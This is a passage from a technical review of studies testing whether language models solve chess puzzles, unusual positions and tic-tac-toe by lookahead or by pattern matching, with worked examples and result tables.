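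*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares models fine-tuned on different kinds of chess data and then trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model to answer directly with the best move led to the strongest play, but the model's later reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable strength, reasoning that matched the moves, and more stable training.

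The mismatch suggests that the first kind of model still chose moves much as it had when it answered immediately, and that its written reasoning had limited influence. If so, a reasoning model's strength can come partly from the strength of its immediate answers. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters that beat the leading open reasoning models at chess, so a small general model can learn the game.

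### How the explanations hold up

Dynomight's second round strongly suggests that instruction tuning does not destroy chess ability, because neither three examples nor a copy of the game could have restored it. The best player in the first round was also instruction-tuned. Chat tuning and the chat format more likely make the ability harder to use. They may also do some lasting damage, since none of Chapman's tuned chat models made legal moves as reliably as the completion model. Testing this would require comparing a chat model that can play with its base model, using a prompt that suits each. Until then, poor play in a chat shows only that the model did not look ahead successfully under that prompt.

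The best explanation for why OpenAI's models played better than the open models of 2024 is that they had more chess in their training data. ChessLLM shows that additional chess data can improve play, and the results from Hwang and colleagues suggest that models play poorly without enough of it. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same GPT-4o played badly with one prompt and well with another. OpenAI also has no visible advantage among newer chat models. On the public rating list, the difference between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 without reasoning is within the margin of error. Either Anthropic has caught up in chess data, or the list's prompt makes it equally hard for both models to draw on their chess training.

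There is little reason to believe that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has a special design, since Karvonen's network and ChessLLM are ordinary transformers and both learned to play reasonable chess. OpenAI has not published the design of its GPT-3.5 models, so a special feature may have helped, but a model doesn't need one to learn chess at this level.

Competition between kinds of data is harder to judge, because a model that trains on more chess games usually also has a larger share of chess in its data. Researchers could separate the two by training several models on the same number of games but different amounts of other text. If the models with more text played worse, that would be evidence of competition. A commenter on Chapman's post proposed studying fine-tuning with a similar model, trained from scratch on half chess and half web text. Researchers could then chat-tune this model and measure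 how much chess ability it loses.

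## Chess puzzles answered at once

A chess puzzle is a position with one clearly best move, usually the start of a short sequence that forces mate or wins material. Puzzles seem to test lookahead more directly than full games do, because the right move can look bad until the solver has seen the reply and the follow-up. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) notes that solutions often involve "temporary concessions" such as giving up a piece. In an ordinary position, several moves are good enough, and a player can often find one by following sensible habits. Puzzles are also easy to mark, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

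Most testers use the public Lichess database, which contains millions of puzzles from real games. Puzzles and players are rated on the same scale. As *D-Skill* (2026) explains, a player rated 1500 solves a puzzle rated 1500 about half the time. The rating therefore measures how hard people find a puzzle, which is related to, but not the same as, the number of plies in the solution.

### A mate in two, ply by ply

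*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the OpenAI paper that disclosed the chess games in GPT-4's training data, includes an easy Lichess puzzle with a rating of 695. White has just moved a rook to c1, attacking the black queen, and it is Black's turn. Capitals are White's pieces:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . p q . . . . .
5  . . . . . b . .
4  . . . Q . . . .
3  P . . . B . . .
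2  . P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The solution starts with 22...Qxc1+. A player who calculates would work through it like this:

1. Black's queen takes the rook and gives check along the bottom row.
2. White's king can't move, because its own pawns stand on f2, g2 and h2 and the queen controls the rest of the row. White can only take the queen with 23. Bxc1 or block the check with 23. Qd1.
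3. After 23. Bxc1, Black has given up a queen for a rook. But the bishop has left e3, where it was blocking the black rook, so 23...Re1 is checkmate. After 23. Qd1, 23...Qxd1 is checkmate.

The rook cannot reach e1 in the starting position, so a solver who considers only Black's current moves will miss the main mate and see a queen taking a defended rook.

But much simpler rules also give Qxc1+ as the first move, such as "take the piece that just moved" or "take the most valuable piece you can". A language model may have learned that a capture on c1 often follows a move to c1. It may also have learned to put a queen or rook on the bottom row when the enemy king is stuck behind three unmoved pawns. A model could apply any of these rules without representing White's reply.

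If White's h-pawn stood on h3 instead of h2, the two capture rules would fail. Both would still choose Qxc1+, but the king could escape to h2 after 23. Bxc1 Re1+, and Black would have lost a queen for a rook. A solver who calculates would avoid the capture, but so would a network with a more detailed pattern that included the pawn on h2. Getting both versions of the position right would therefore rule out only the crudest shortcuts.

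In puzzles with several moves, the first move is normally the best test of lookahead. In a mate in two, for example, once the tester plays White's reply and asks again, the model only has to find a mate in one. It can therefore complete the solution without having planned it at the start.

### gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with full game records

Carlini expected puzzles to be especially hard for a model that only predicts text. He indexed about 0.1% of all Lichess games and kept the several thousand puzzles that came from them, so that each puzzle had a full game record. The program played the opponent's replies, and the model failed the puzzle if it made any wrong or illegal move.

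Carlini graphed the success rates for puzzle ratings from 400 to 2400. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) followed his method on 10,000 Lichess puzzles rated 399 to 2867, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% overall. It must have found the correct first move in at least that share of puzzles, since a wrong first move fails the puzzle. The researchers' own chess-only network, which does no explicit search, solved 95.4%.

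Carlini describes two puzzles in detail. In one, rated 2600, the model correctly captured on e5 with its queen although a pawn defended the square. The pawn could not recapture without allowing mate on the back rank. In the other, the model should simply have pushed a pawn, but it played 39...h5, a pointless move.

The first puzzle is weaker evidence of deep calculation than its rating suggests. Like the worked example, it depends on a threat of back-rank mate, one of the most common themes in chess. It is also one success chosen from thousands of attempts. The second puzzle shows that the model's success doesn't depend only on how far ahead it has to look, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't find the right move. The model may have been predicting a human mistake, as in its full games.

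### Kagi's 1,000 positions

For *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), the search company Kagi tested chat models in March 2024 and added GPT-4o in May. Kagi gave each model the same 1,000 Lichess puzzles as FEN strings, with instructions to output only the best move. One Gemini model did not comply, so Kagi gave it no score.

| Model | Solved | Illegal answers | Solved, as a share of legal answers |
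|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8% | 59.0% | 9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 81.3% | 2% |

Baselines from a later study help interpret these scores. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to mark the best move on a picture of the board. On their 10,000 test puzzles, a random legal move was right 5.5% of the time. Choosing checkmate if available, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check was right 38.0% of the time, even though this rule ignores the opponent's possible replies.

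GPT-4 scored well below that rule, and the legal answers from gpt-3.5-turbo were hardly better than random moves. GPT-4o scored above the rule, but its lead may be smaller than it looks. Razlighi and colleagues chose puzzles from every rating band, including above 2500, while Kagi chose them at random. The rule would probably do better on Kagi's puzzles, which should include fewer very hard ones.

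GPT-4o's result also shows that puzzle scores and playing strength can differ widely. Kagi converted its score to an "adjusted Elo" of 1790, but warned readers to treat the number sceptically. On the public rating list, a later version of GPT-4o playing without reasoning is rated far below the random mover. Part of the explanation is that a model fails only one puzzle when it gives an illegal answer, but can lose a whole game after two. Puzzles also favour captures and checks, while much of a game consists of quieter moves.

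Kagi suspected that training data mattered a great deal and warned that the puzzles could end up in it. In a 2025 forum thread started by alexop, the maintainer of Kagi's test reported that GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, had solved 85% of the puzzles. The maintainer called this "somewhat scary" if the model had not trained on them. It may well have, since the positions and their solutions had been public for about a year by then.

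### Why the two tests are hard to compare

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of puzzles given as game records, and gpt-3.5-turbo solved 2.3% of those given as FEN. It would be a mistake to treat the whole difference as a difference in chess ability. One is a completion model and the other a chat model, and the earlier experiments on prompts show how much that can matter. The input format matters as well. Many chat models have trouble reading FEN, and FEN also leaves out the opponent's last move, which a game record includes. Lichess puzzles usually begin just after a mistake, so that move is a valuable clue. In the worked example, a model given only the FEN can't tell that the rook on c1 has just moved.

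The scoring may have differed too. Carlini required the complete solution, as did Ruoss and colleagues, but Kagi's description mentions only the best move. If Kagi marked only the first move, its test was easier in this respect, and equal scoring would widen the gap between the two models.

Kagi's prompts may also have been flawed. The example on its page is a request for White's best move, but in the FEN it is Black's turn and Black's king is in check. The likely cause is the format of the Lichess database, which stores the position before the opponent's last move and then lists that move first. A prompt that used the stored position unchanged would show the board one ply too early. This could have lowered every model's score, but it can hardly have made every puzzle unanswerable, since GPT-4o solved half of them.

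OpenAI's puzzle test avoided some of these differences. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gave base models from the GPT-4 family the moves leading up to each puzzle and scored only the first move of the answer. Without puzzle training, larger models were more accurate. This fits the view that the game record helps, but OpenAI did not also present the puzzles as FEN. A clean comparison would test one model on the same positions in both formats, and would add the last move to some of the FEN prompts to measure how much of the benefit comes from knowing that move.

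### A small network that knows only puzzles

Tang tested how little a model needs to solve chess puzzles. KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that reads one character at a time, was trained only on FEN positions paired with the best move, so it had never seen ordinary English or even a complete game record. Tang mainly compared it with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites.

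The test had 100 puzzles each for mate in one, two and three, making 600 positions. A model solved a puzzle if it found a correct move in each of that puzzle's positions. Any move that kept the fastest mate counted as correct.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Positions correct | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles | 71.9% | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, trained on engine games | 2.1% | 2.2% | 28.3% |
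| KinGPT, trained on both | 74.5% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT, base version | 16.1% | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT, chat version | 10.9% | 21.3% | 76.3% |

The figures in the first two columns are midpoints of 99% confidence intervals and are slightly closer to 50% than the raw scores. For example, full-strength Stockfish found every move but is listed at 98.9%. The 2.1% for the version trained on engine games corresponds to three puzzles out of 300.

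That version's failure doesn't show that puzzle skill comes only from puzzles, because it had just 54,681 training positions, while the puzzle version had 13.3 million. Judging by the length of the training runs, the engine-game version must have seen each position thousands of times and the puzzle version hundreds of times. A network that sees so few positions so often can memorize them without learning the rules. Most of its answers were illegal, so the test could not show how well it chose between sensible moves. Karvonen's small network also learned from games, yet nearly all its moves were legal. A fair test would train one copy of KinGPT on puzzle positions and another on the same number of game positions.

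The result for the puzzle version of KinGPT is sounder. Tang removed every test position from its training data, and it still beat a model 120 times its size by more than 50 percentage points. KinGPT had the advantage of training on exactly the task in the test, which suggests that a high puzzle score may come from practice on puzzles and be a poor measure of how well a model understands the rest of chess.

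Tang also tried telling ChessGPT how many moves the mate would take. This should help a solver who calculates, because the solver then knows what to look for and when to stop. The base version's accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could be chance. ChessGPT's developers had reported a rise from 26.5% to 71.4% with the same kind of hint, so the effect may depend on the exact prompt or puzzles.

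### Pattern matching and lookahead can work together

Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern matching. The results make this plausible, but they don't rule out lookahead in KinGPT, because Tang measured only its answers. A small network trained on millions of forced mates might learn to represent the opponent's reply and the follow-up, since that would help it predict the best move. KinGPT's score can't show whether it does this, because Stockfish's weakest level, which searches ahead but is designed to play badly, solved 63.7% of the same puzzles, slightly fewer than KinGPT.

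Razlighi and colleagues tested more directly whether their image generators relied on recall. Copying the answer from the most similar training position solved 18.6% of the puzzles, while their image model solved 56.0%. On puzzles that differed from every training position on at least 13 squares, copying solved 8.7% and the model solved 50.4%, so the model had learned something that applied to new positions.

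They also changed a single piece, as with the h-pawn in the worked example. When the best move stayed the same, the model kept its move 82.3% of the time. When the best move changed, the model still kept its old move 35.3% of the time and found the new best move 39.5% of the time. It responded to details that mattered, but less reliably than a player who calculated each line would. These models are image generators trained on up to three million puzzles, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, though the same test could be used on them.

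In practice the two explanations overlap. In the worked example, the bishop on e3 defends the rook on c1 and blocks the e-file, and it can't do both after Black captures. A network could play 22...Qxc1+ because it has learned from examples that a capture is usually good when a defender has two jobs, which is a pattern in the current board. Another network might play the same move because it also represents the rook's arrival on e1 after the bishop has moved. That network is looking ahead, even though it learned to do so from examples.

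Human players also combine pattern recognition and calculation. A commenter in alexop's thread solved a famous mate in two by Paul Morphy at once, having seen it many times, but estimated that it would otherwise have taken about a minute. Patterns can also suggest which moves are worth calculating, and they can override a correct calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles that Leela solved in its middle layers but got wrong in its final answer. Of these, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles it solved.

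### Does accuracy fall with depth?

A better test would compare puzzles that are alike except in the length of their solutions. A network that can look only three plies ahead should do much worse when the first move depends on the fifth. If it relies on patterns, its accuracy should depend more on how familiar the pattern is.

Tang tested the version of KinGPT trained on both puzzles and games on separate samples of 100 puzzles per theme. It found the first move in 84.7% of mates in one and 82.8% of mates in two. The theme mattered much more than the two extra plies: the model scored 91.3% on back-row mates, 55.6% on sacrifices and 48.1% on puzzles about trapping a piece. This seems to reflect familiar patterns more than a limit on depth, but a network that could look three plies ahead would also do about equally well on mates in one and two. Tang also graded most puzzles that didn't involve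 mate more strictly, accepting only the listed solution.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) sorts its 559 test puzzles by the number of moves the solver must find, from one to five. Length is hard to separate from difficulty for people in this set, because all the puzzles with one or two moves are rated below 2000 and all the longer ones are rated 2000 or more. A drop in accuracy between two and three moves could therefore come from the extra depth or from whatever else makes the longer puzzles hard. Comparing three-move and five-move puzzles within one rating band would be more informative.

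Puzzle ratings aren't a reliable measure of calculation depth either. After OpenAI fine-tuned its base models only on easy puzzles, they improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before, or slightly worse. This may mean that the training didn't teach them a general way to calculate, but the harder puzzles may also involve less familiar patterns. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also notes that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

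New positions would at least reduce the problem of leaked answers. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that were generated with Stockfish and appear in no other source. It excludes puzzles solved by taking an undefended piece or by taking a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. In the current version, from October 2026, models are told to work through each problem carefully and can write up to a million tokens, so the scores don't measure immediate answers. The two best of five human players solved 75% of a sample, and one of them averaged two minutes per puzzle.

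The same positions could test immediate play if models were asked for a move with no written reasoning, but the filter would still allow some shortcuts. It would keep the worked example, because Black's queen is worth more than the rook it takes and the bishop defends the rook. A model could still solve a puzzle like that by capturing the piece on c1, whatever it is.

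## Unfamiliar positions and improbable move histories

A model may simply recall a strong move in a well-known position, and even a new puzzle can contain a familiar pattern. Several groups have therefore tested models on positions and game records that hardly ever occur in normal play. Models that answer immediately do much worse on them. The reason is less clear, because strange positions are often also difficult.

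### Openings, random moves and scattered pieces

Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions. The first contains well-known openings from the Lichess masters database, such as the Ruy Lopez. The second contains positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side, excluding any found in the database. These positions look odd but still have nearly all their pieces.

For the third set, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It followed the basic rules for a legal position, so neither side had two queens and the player not on move was never in check. The boards otherwise have little in common with positions from real games.

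The models received every position as FEN and had to give their move before the rationale. Across all three sets, 74.7% of GPT-3.5's answers were illegal, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But on the scattered boards, each model gave illegal answers at least 70% of the time.

Those figures use standard chess notation. The same answers also gave each move as a starting and a landing square, and the table uses that version, which changes the numbers by several points but not the pattern. The last three columns give the average centipawn loss of the legal moves.

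| Model | Illegal, openings | Illegal, random plies | Illegal, scattered | Loss, openings | Loss, random plies | Loss, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 186 |

Models from other companies showed the same pattern. In standard notation, the illegal-move rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.2% on openings to 8.2% after random plies and 51.6% on scattered boards. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and then 72.0%.

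Claude's last figure partly reflects a formatting problem. Claude reasoned first and hit the length limit in 201 answers, 200 of them on scattered boards, and almost none of these gave a legal move. Without those answers the rate is 54.3%, still far above its rate on the other two sets.

The quality of the legal moves fell too. In opening positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much per legal move as a random player would. On boards with scattered pieces, the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random.

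Newer models improved mainly on familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss, counting illegal moves, fell by 71% on openings, 35% after random plies and 9% on scattered boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, it fell by 70%, 11% and 6%. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, but two comparisons between one company's models are too few to establish a trend. Gemini's lower illegal-move rate on scattered boards suggests progress there had not stopped.

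### Why the scattered boards are hard

The player to move is in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the positions after random plies. Check rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal, and positions with check account for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves on scattered boards. In one example, White is in check and should play Kb6, after which Black can't stop the pawn on b7 from promoting. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, but both moves would have left the king in check. GPT-4o tried to move the pawn sideways from b7 to g7.

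Escaping check can take one ply of lookahead, so many of the illegal answers may come from the models' trouble looking ahead rather than from the unfamiliar board. But even in positions without check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% after random plies to 51.7% on scattered boards.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models generalize poorly. They argue that the rules are the same in every position, so someone who has learned them should be slower on a strange board but not less accurate. They cite an experiment in which human players looked for double checks on boards that used either the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed the players down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. But the players had time to slow down, unlike a model that has to answer immediately. Nobody gave the 1,500 positions to people, and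 a person given a FEN string and two seconds to answer might also make many illegal moves.

The evidence on move quality is weaker because the sets of positions differ in difficulty. Even Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per move, lost an average of 54 centipawns on its worst set and 4 on its best, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the ratio between scattered boards and openings was about 16. Pleiss and colleagues partly correct for difficulty by comparing each model with random play, but the model's average covers only the positions where it found a legal move, while the random player's covers all 500. The models seldom found a legal move in positions with check, so the comparison is biased if a random move loses more or fewer centipawns in those positions than in others. Averaging both over the same positions would remove this bias.

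The input format may also have hurt the models, because a strange FEN string probably splits into tokens that a model has rarely seen together. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a model that needs familiar chunks of text has still failed to generalize. That is a fair judgment of the whole system, but it leaves open whether the model could choose a good move once it had read the board correctly.

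The positions after random plies could test this, because each has a game record that could be given to a model instead of the FEN. Pleiss and colleagues did not try that, and did not test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model rarely made an illegal move in Acher's games with random openings. In their newer study, the models without reasoning worked from FEN and gave illegal answers in at least 8% of similar single positions.

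A fourth set of positions that are new but look normal could also help, by separating the effect of novelty from that of strangeness. Such positions were common after about move nine in 50 games that Pleiss and colleagues simulated with strong engine moves. Pleiss and colleagues propose a similar follow-up, using rare but reachable positions with matching material and numbers of legal moves.

### What moderate reasoning changed

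With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets, and its illegal-move rate on scattered boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. The average loss, again counting illegal moves, fell by 77% on openings, 85% after random plies and 65% on scattered boards. In the example with the pawn on b7, the model now answered the check with a legal capture, but the capture gave up a winning position.

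GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per scattered position. Pleiss and colleagues divide the improvement from reasoning by the number of tokens and get 22.5% per thousand tokens on openings but only 3.8% on scattered boards. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. The calculation can't support this conclusion because improvement is capped at 100%, so at 17,000 tokens even perfect play on the scattered boards would give only 5.9% per thousand.

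The drop in illegal moves is more informative. The same model applied the rules correctly on most of the scattered boards once it could write out its reasoning, so a lack of knowledge about the rules can't explain most of its illegal immediate answers. The model seems to have the necessary knowledge but often fails to apply it without written reasoning.

### The same board with a different past

Carlini's experiment kept the position the same and changed the moves that led to it. Carlini used proofgame, a program that searches for a legal sequence of moves from the start of the game to a given position. These sequences can be absurd. In Carlini's example, a player loses a queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, then gives the knight away.

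With improbable move histories, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was about half as successful as with the real ones. Carlini suggested that the odd moves may make the record look like a game between weak players, so the model predicts moves a weak player would make. People raise the same concern about games against a random opponent. Alternatively, he suggested, the odd moves may damage the model's internal representation of the board.

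Two other factors could contribute. The model may have seen some of the real games in training, since they are public, and recalled what came next. An invented history may also leave out the opponent's real last move, which is a useful clue in a puzzle. Replacing only each game's early moves and keeping the last few would remove the second factor.

Several tests could help separate Carlini's two explanations:

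- Count the illegal answers separately. Weak players' games on Lichess contain bad moves but no illegal ones, so imitation should produce legal mistakes, while a damaged board should also produce illegal moves. Carlini counted both simply as failures.
- Ask the model where the pieces stand after each history. If it answers equally well after both, the board is probably intact.
- Make the players look weak without making the game hard to follow, for instance with a few crude blunders by pieces that soon leave the board. Compare this with a history of sensible moves in which many pieces change places. Imitation should do more harm in the first case and a damaged board in the second.

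Most researchers can no longer run these tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but they can use other models. Experiments with small chess-only networks already provide some evidence.

### Weak play or a damaged board

Karvonen's small chess-only network also plays much worse when a game begins with 20 random moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether the network was imitating weak players.

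Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, while a probe trained on a network with random weights was right about 70% of the time. Of 4,000 games that began with random moves, the probe classified 99.4% as low-skill. This fits the imitation explanation, but the probe had only two labels, and random moves look more like weak play than strong play.

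Karvonen then found stronger evidence by averaging the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and adding the difference to the activations while the network played. This raised its score after random moves from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same change raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

The change restored about half of the performance the network had lost, although the position and the move history stayed the same. The network could therefore play much better after random moves than it normally did, as the imitation explanation predicts. The other half of the loss could have a different cause, or the method may be too crude to restore everything. The added numbers might also have improved the network's representation of the board. Measuring how accurately the network represents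 the board with and without the change would test that.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested more directly whether networks lose track of the board. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, had each one play Black against programs that made only legal moves, and counted the games in which the network replied with an illegal move.

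The result depended heavily on the training data. Against a random opponent, a network trained to predict moves from 16 million human games, a collection Karvonen also used, made an illegal move in 10.7% of its games, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on 500,000 high-quality games. When White instead played the moves that the network itself considered most likely, the figures were 28.7% for the first network and 51.3% for the second. Random moves thus increased the share of games with an illegal move only for the network with less training data, although games against a random opponent may also have been shorter, leaving fewer chances for an illegal move.

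A more adversarial opponent could make almost any network play an illegal move. One program used the network's own probabilities to pick the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. A strange move history can therefore disrupt a network's tracking of the board, but random moves alone often don't if the network was trained on enough chess.

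Imitation looks like the more important factor for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The model made very few illegal moves after Acher's random openings, and Chapman found that a related chat model chose better moves in games between stronger players. But proofgame histories may be harder to follow than a random opening, so the model could also have lost track of the board in some of Carlini's positions.

Imitation could also have affected the results of Pleiss and colleagues. Even without the list of moves, a board after 20 random plies looks like one from a beginners' game, and a model may respond with a beginner's move even when asked for the best one. If so, the models can choose better moves than these results suggest. Imitation can't explain the illegal moves, though.

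### Mirrored and rotated boards

The symmetries of chess provide another test. If neither side can castle, a position and its left-right mirror image are equally good for White. Swapping the colours and flipping the board turns an advantage for White into an equal advantage for Black. If there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, rotating the board by 180 degrees also leaves the evaluation unchanged.

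Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these symmetries to test how six models evaluate positions, asking for a score in centipawns rather than a move. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, and the other five did not. The table gives the share of 500 pairs in which the two scores agreed to within 300 centipawns, after reversing the sign for swapped colours. The last column compares scores for a FEN string and for a description of the same position in words.

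| Model | Mirrored | Colours swapped | Rotated | FEN and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 2.8% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 75.4% | 3.2% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.0% | 77.4% | 1.6% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 71.0% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.8% | 34.0% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 27.2% | 32.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% |

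All six models failed on rotated boards, and many of their answers show that they misread the FEN. Across the models, 1,367 answers on rotated positions got no score, compared with 355 on the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those 1,367 answers, the model wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. The first two rows of a FEN string usually contain the black king, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions they contained the white one.

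Hu and colleagues made these positions by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, so the boards were strange even before rotation. The models' scores for the unrotated boards were also further from Stockfish's than in any other set. Poor evaluation of both boards may therefore explain some of the disagreement between a model's scores for the unrotated and rotated versions.

Agreement on the other tests can also be misleading, because a model that scored every position zero would give perfectly consistent scores. The positions used to compare FEN with words came from the first 8 to 20 plies of real games, when the two sides are often about equal, so similar scores were fairly easy to produce. The high figures in the last column therefore don't establish that the models read FEN reliably.

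In one position, Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 447 centipawns. Swapping the colours gave White nearly the same advantage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored the position as 450 centipawns in Black's favour. DeepSeek Chat correctly reversed its score.

These results concern evaluation, but a model can choose a good move even if it scores the position wrongly. Researchers could test move choice the same way, by asking for the best move in a position and in its mirror image. If the model prefers a knight move to the left in the first, it should prefer the matching move to the right in the second, at least when one move is clearly best. Random legal moves would provide a baseline, which the evaluation test lacks.

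### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 is a chess variant in which the back-row pieces start in one of 960 arrangements. Standard openings no longer apply, but the pieces move as usual. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested the leading chat models of the time on one of these arrangements, with the knights and bishops swapped. The models had to say whether each of 400 four-move openings was legal. Half were, so guessing would score 50%.

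Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 73.8% with the normal starting position and 50.0% with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-3.5 fell from 60.1% to 54.4%, which is within the range of chance. GPT-4 could not use the new arrangement to check the moves, even though it always answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked where the knights and bishops started.

Written reasoning raised GPT-4's score to 87.8% with the normal arrangement but only to 53.6% with the swapped one. The limited computation in an immediate answer therefore can't fully explain this failure. GPT-4 may have kept assuming the usual setup even while it reasoned. The result is more than three years old and is weak evidence of how current models would do.

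A network trained on far more positions makes legal moves much more often. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions in FEN, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move. The network plays without search or written reasoning, and nothing forces its moves to be legal. In Chess960 starting positions, which were absent from its training data, it chose a legal move 96.5% of the time. In full Chess960 games, 99.4% of its moves were legal.

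It also played legal moves 90.2% of the time on boards with only the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. These boards are easier than the scattered ones in that Black has only a king and White is never in check. But even in the scattered positions without check, more than half of GPT-4o's answers were illegal.

The network's playing strength carried over to Chess960 less well than its knowledge of the rules. Mészáros and colleagues found that it finished between Stockfish's skill levels 2 and 3 in a tournament of normal chess. In Chess960 it finished between levels 0 and 1, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Its Lichess ratings, 1550 in normal chess and 1571 in Chess960, can't be compared directly because they come from different pools of games.

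The network evidently learned rules that apply to unfamiliar boards, but its habits of good play depend more on familiar ones. A transformer can thus produce mostly legal moves on very strange boards without written reasoning. Like ChessLLM's results, this suggests that chat models struggle with FEN mainly because of their training data, rather than a general limit on what a network can do in an immediate answer.

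## Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are solved games, so a program can determine the result of every position under perfect play and mark every move right or wrong. In chess, an engine can estimate that a move loses the equivalent of half a pawn, but nobody knows whether the starting position is a win or a draw. The rules of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are also very short. A move is illegal only if the square is taken, the column is full or the location doesn't exist, so it is easy to tell weak play from rule-breaking.

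Few studies have used these games to test immediate answers. Most studies of these games ask models to reason in writing first or allow it. No published test of either game includes a check as strict as the one Subramani used for general-knowledge questions.

### Size and results under perfect play

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a 3×3 grid, and three in a line wins. Perfect play leads to a draw. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six squares each, and four in a line wins. The first player can force a win. Rada and Lisý (2026) note in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* that if both sides play perfectly, the win comes on move 41, leaving one square empty.

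*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and game tests, gives about 10^3 possible positions for tic-tac-toe and 10^13 for Connect Four, both far fewer than for chess.

These results mean that a model can at best draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. At Connect Four, a model that moves second against a perfect opponent will lose whatever it plays, so its score reflects its skill only in games where it moves first.

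Tic-tac-toe is also small enough to play well without lookahead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that follows a ranked list of rules: win, block, make a fork, prevent a fork, then prefer the centre, the opposite corner, any corner and finally a side. The rules needed 80 stored exceptions, or 1.8% of unfinished positions. That percentage implies about 4,400 such positions, few enough for a language model to memorize.

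### A fork in tic-tac-toe

A fork is a move that creates two threats at once, so the opponent can block only one. In this position, it is O's turn. The letters on the left name the squares.

```
A B C      X . .
D E F      . O .
G H I      . . X
```

A corner looks natural for O, because each corner lies on three lines and each side square on only two. But the corner loses:

1. O takes C and threatens to complete C-E-G.
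2. X blocks at G, which also threatens D (completing A-D-G) and H (completing G-H-I).
3. O blocks one of the two.
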